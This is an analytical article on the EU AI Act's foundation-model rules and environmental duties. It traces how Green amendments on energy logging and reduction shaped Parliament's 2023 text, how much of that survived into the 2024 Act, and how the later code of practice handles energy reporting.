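The duties for Annex III systems, including the rights assessment, were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay them, mainly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. Under its proposal, the duties would start by 2 December 2027 at the latest for Annex III systems, and by 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. The package of June 2026, which the Greens considered unnecessary, included a delay.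 The group had wanted the Act to start much sooner in 2022, when Lagodinsky proposed that it apply six months after entering into force instead of the 24 months the Commission had proposed.

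## The foundation model article and the environmental duties

The high-risk rules depend on what a system is used for, but a model like the one behind ChatGPT has no single use. Parliament therefore wrote a separate article for such models, Article 28b, and put one of its main environmental duties there. The Greens claimed credit for the environmental duties but not for the rest of the article, and the published drafts largely support them on both points.

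### Why the Commission's proposal missed these models

The Commission's proposal tied a provider's duties to the intended purpose of its system. Suppose a small firm builds software for ranking job candidates on top of another company's language model. Under the proposal, the small firm would be the provider of a high-risk system and would have to examine the training data for bias. Only the model's developer would know what those data were, but it would have no such duty because it had not made a hiring tool. A recital in the proposal, reproduced by Parltrack, mentioned suppliers of "pre-trained models" but said only that they should cooperate "as appropriate".

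The Greens had seen part of the problem by June 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out. Lagodinsky's amendment on systems with undetermined uses would have made a general chatbot high-risk, with all the duties of that category. But Geese's amendments on providers' duties do not mention general-purpose or foundation models, and they left the recital on pre-trained models almost unchanged.

The member states had been discussing general-purpose AI in the Council since November 2021. Their December 2022 position covered it but left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk requirements should apply to it. In March 2023 Benifei and Tudorache circulated their own first draft. A later draft, seen by Euractiv, separated foundation models from other general-purpose AI and gave them stricter rules. The only significant late change before the April deal was a requirement that developers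 of generative AI respect EU law and fundamental rights, including freedom of expression.

Parliament defined a foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many different tasks. It defined a general-purpose AI system as one that people could use for purposes it was not specifically designed for. GPT-4 was therefore a foundation model, while a chatbot built on it was a general-purpose system. Article 28b placed its duties on the model's developer.

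In the Greens/EFA press release on the June 2023 vote, Van Sparrentak said that Parliament was "the first to call for strict and binding rules" for models like ChatGPT. This is fair if the emphasis is on "strict", since the Council had also wanted binding rules but had postponed deciding what they would contain.

### The duties in Article 28b

Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by the law firm Covington, called these duties perhaps the most significant change from the Commission's and the Council's texts. A developer had to meet them before putting a model on the market, even if it released the model under an open-source licence. Most were versions of requirements the Commission had written for high-risk systems. Euractiv's report on the deal does not attribute any of them to a political group, and only the duty on energy has a clear Green precedent.

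The first duty in the European Parliament's text was to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers also had to document any risks they could not remove. Geese had wanted to add the environment and democracy to the interests that the high-risk rules protect. Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques, a Portuguese member of S&D, had wanted the same, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2021/0106(COD)*. The list of risks therefore does not show which group influenced it.

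The article allowed developers to use only datasets whose sources they had examined for suitability and bias. Geese had asked providers of high-risk systems to verify that their data sources were legal. This is a different test, because a dataset can be suitable and still contain pirated books.

The article also required "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (people's ability to correct the model), safety and cybersecurity throughout a model's life. Developers had to test extensively for these qualities, but the text cited the use of independent experts only as an example of a suitable method. Geese had wanted an independent body to measure the accuracy of every high-risk system. There is no sign that the Greens proposed the testing duty for foundation models, and its wording is softer than what they had asked for elsewhere.

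The remaining general duties were administrative. Developers had to write technical documentation and instructions for the companies that build on their models, and keep the documentation for ten years. They also had to set up a quality management system and register the model in an EU database. There is no record of the Greens proposing any of these duties.

Developers of generative AI also had to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI system, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the copyrighted material used in training. The summary would have helped authors find out whether a company had used their work, but it did not oblige the company to pay them. The Greens' closest request, from Geese, was much harsher and would have let authorities order the deletion of an AI system, along with its training data and outputs, if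 its development had infringed intellectual property rights. Geese's amendments did not propose a public summary.

### Where the environmental duties came from

According to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, data centres accounted for up to 1.5% of global electricity demand in 2024, and the International Energy Agency expects their demand to double by 2030. The Commission had left AI's environmental impact to voluntary codes of conduct. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based campaign group, objected in its recommendations, *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), that this "does not go far enough".

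Members of several groups wanted to go further. In January 2022 Margrete Auken, a Danish Green, proposed in the environment committee that greenhouse gas emissions should count among the harms that make a system high-risk (Parltrack, *68 Amendments of Margrete AUKEN related to 2021/0106(COD)*). Susana Solís Pérez, a Spanish member of Renew, wrote the committee's opinion and wanted the Act to protect the environment in the same way as health, safety and fundamental rights (European Parliament, 2022). The general idea was therefore not exclusive to the Greens.

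The energy rules have a clearer origin. In June 2022 Geese proposed a new Article 10a, which required developers of high-risk systems to use state-of-the-art methods to reduce energy use, resource use and waste. The systems also had to be able to measure and log their consumption. The Commission would have set the measurement procedures, so that people could compare systems.

Much of this wording reappears in a draft compromise on the "Sustainability of high-risk AI systems", which FEDMA, a marketing industry association, reproduces in *AI Act Changes following EP political compromise 2 May 2023* (2023). It also reappears in Article 28b, including the phrase "energy efficiency, and the overall efficiency of the system". The negotiators probably started from Geese's article, kept only the logging for high-risk systems, and moved the duty to save energy to foundation models.

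Parliament weakened the environmental duty in Geese's text. Developers of foundation models had to follow "applicable standards" to reduce energy use, but only once those standards existed. The models still had to be able to measure and log their energy and resource consumption, but other environmental effects counted only "where technically feasible", a condition that Geese's text did not contain. But Geese's article covered only high-risk systems, and Parliament extended the duty to some of the models that use the most energy.

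Article 12(2a) required high-risk systems to be able to record their energy consumption and to measure or calculate their resource use and environmental impact throughout their life cycle. This would have given researchers and regulators figures they often lack, but it set no limit on consumption.

Article 4a was the weakest of the three provisions. Everyone covered by the law was to make their "best efforts" to follow six principles, one of which was to develop and use AI in an environmentally friendly manner, but the article also stated that the principles created no new obligations. Euractiv traced the text to the co-rapporteurs' office, and the principles closely follow a 2019 list from an expert group advising the Commission. Geese had also wanted principles for all AI systems, but the examples in that amendment were transparency, the right to an explanation and the right to object.

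The versions compare as follows:

| Subject | Geese's amendments, June 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use of high-risk systems | Reduce it; be able to measure and log it | Be able to record it | Left to standards and voluntary codes |
| Energy use of foundation models | No separate rule | Reduce it once standards exist; be able to measure and log it | Document known or estimated consumption |
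| Environment in the rights assessment | Impact over the whole life cycle, including energy | Foreseeable harm from using the system | Dropped |

Van Sparrentak had credited the Greens with better monitoring, design requirements and reporting obligations. This describes the text accurately. *Greening AI* (Perez Victorio, Celeste and Quintavalla, 2024) confirms that Parliament's amendments required companies to disclose energy consumption during development and use, and that environmental rules entered the Act only with those amendments.

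The Greens also mostly deserve the credit for the rules on energy, because the wording matches a Green amendment almost a year older. Parltrack does not show who else signed it, and an outside organisation may have supplied the text, as may have happened with the migration items. Still, the larger groups seem to have had little interest in the subject. In Appraise Network's *Twin transition*, an aide to Axel Voss of the EPP recalled that Parliament hardly discussed the link between digital and environmental policy, apart from the energy use of foundation models. Without the Greens, Parliament would probably have protected the environment in general terms but might not have required anyone to log energy use.

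### What the 2024 Act requires

The final Act calls foundation models general-purpose AI models and divides Parliament's duties between two groups of providers. Both groups must document their models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The summary covers all training content, not only copyrighted material as in Parliament's version.

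Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, reduce that risk, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its definition of systemic risk covers harm to health, safety, fundamental rights and society, but does not mention the environment.

The technical documentation must state the model's known or estimated energy consumption. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, a provider that does not know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources used. The provider gives this documentation to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request but does not have to publish it. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk, although Parliament had wanted to include them all.

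The final Act dropped the duty to reduce energy use. Article 40 instead requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies for ways to reduce the resources that high-risk systems consume and to develop general-purpose models more efficiently. The Commission had sent those bodies a request in May 2023, many months before the Act was final, according to SDIA, an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure. Companies can also adopt environmental commitments through voluntary codes, much as the Commission had proposed in 2021. The principles of Article 4a remain only in a recital.

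Geese wanted the Commission to review AI's environmental impact every two years and consider new laws. The Act requires a narrower review. By August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models and consider whether binding measures are needed.

### The energy rules since August 2025

The duties for general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025, but the Act gave the Commission the power to fine providers of these models only from August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties started have until August 2027 to comply.

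Before the duties started, Alder, Ebert and colleagues (2024) criticised the Act in *AI, Climate, and Transparency* for leaving inference, the computation a model does each time it answers a query, out of what providers must report. This omission can be large for a popular model. If training takes 50 gigawatt-hours and each answer takes 0.3 watt-hours, a model that gives a billion answers a day will use more energy for inference than it did for training in less than six months. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) proposed an interpretation of the Act that would include inference in the reporting.

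The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, partly did so. Its documentation form has fields for the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, and the amount of computation inference takes on a benchmark. An authority can use the second figure to compare models' efficiency, but cannot calculate a model's total consumption without knowing how much people use it.

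The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. Meta and xAI still have to document energy use but may do it in another form. Because the documentation is not public, outsiders cannot tell how many providers measure their consumption rather than estimate it.

### Two accounts from the Green side

When Parliament approved the final Act in March 2024, the Greens/EFA press release was favourable. Lagodinsky listed "the introduction of environmental obligations" among the improvements on the Commission's proposal. Van Sparrentak said that the largest models would have to be "fully tested before entering the EU" and that their developers would have to be more transparent about how much energy they use. Neither mentioned that the negotiators had removed most of the environmental rules the group had celebrated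 nine months earlier. Van Sparrentak's description of the testing is generous, since providers do much of it themselves, and they have to disclose energy use only to authorities.

The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The EU AI Act and environmental protection* (2024), published less than a month later, was much harsher. The foundation is affiliated with the German Greens, though a note says the commentary does not necessarily reflect its views. The commentary called the Act a "missed opportunity" and objected that the energy rule applies only to general-purpose AI and does not cover water, minerals or electronic waste. It also said standards were unlikely to help much, because many members of the standards bodies come from companies that would bear the cost and following the standards is mostly voluntary.

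Its argument for making the figures public rested on a case from Chile. Residents of Cerrillos had to go to court to learn more about a planned Google data centre, which would have used about 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day in a region with severe droughts. They later won a ruling that suspended construction. The AI Act's documentation would not have helped them, because it covers models and not the data centres where they run.

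Other German environmental experts reached a similar conclusion. During the trilogues, Öko-Institut's *The European Parliament’s amendments to the AI Act* judged Parliament's environmental amendments feasible. Peter Gailhofer of the institute later said in its article *Ally or adversary* that the final text contained "barely any binding provisions of relevance to the environment". The article also says providers must report water use, but the Act's annex mentions only energy.

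The group's account is easier to defend when the EU is compared with other countries. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026) examined eleven jurisdictions and found few energy disclosure rules specific to AI outside the EU. It recommended amending the AI Act so that developers would also have to disclose the energy used in inference and where the computing takes place.
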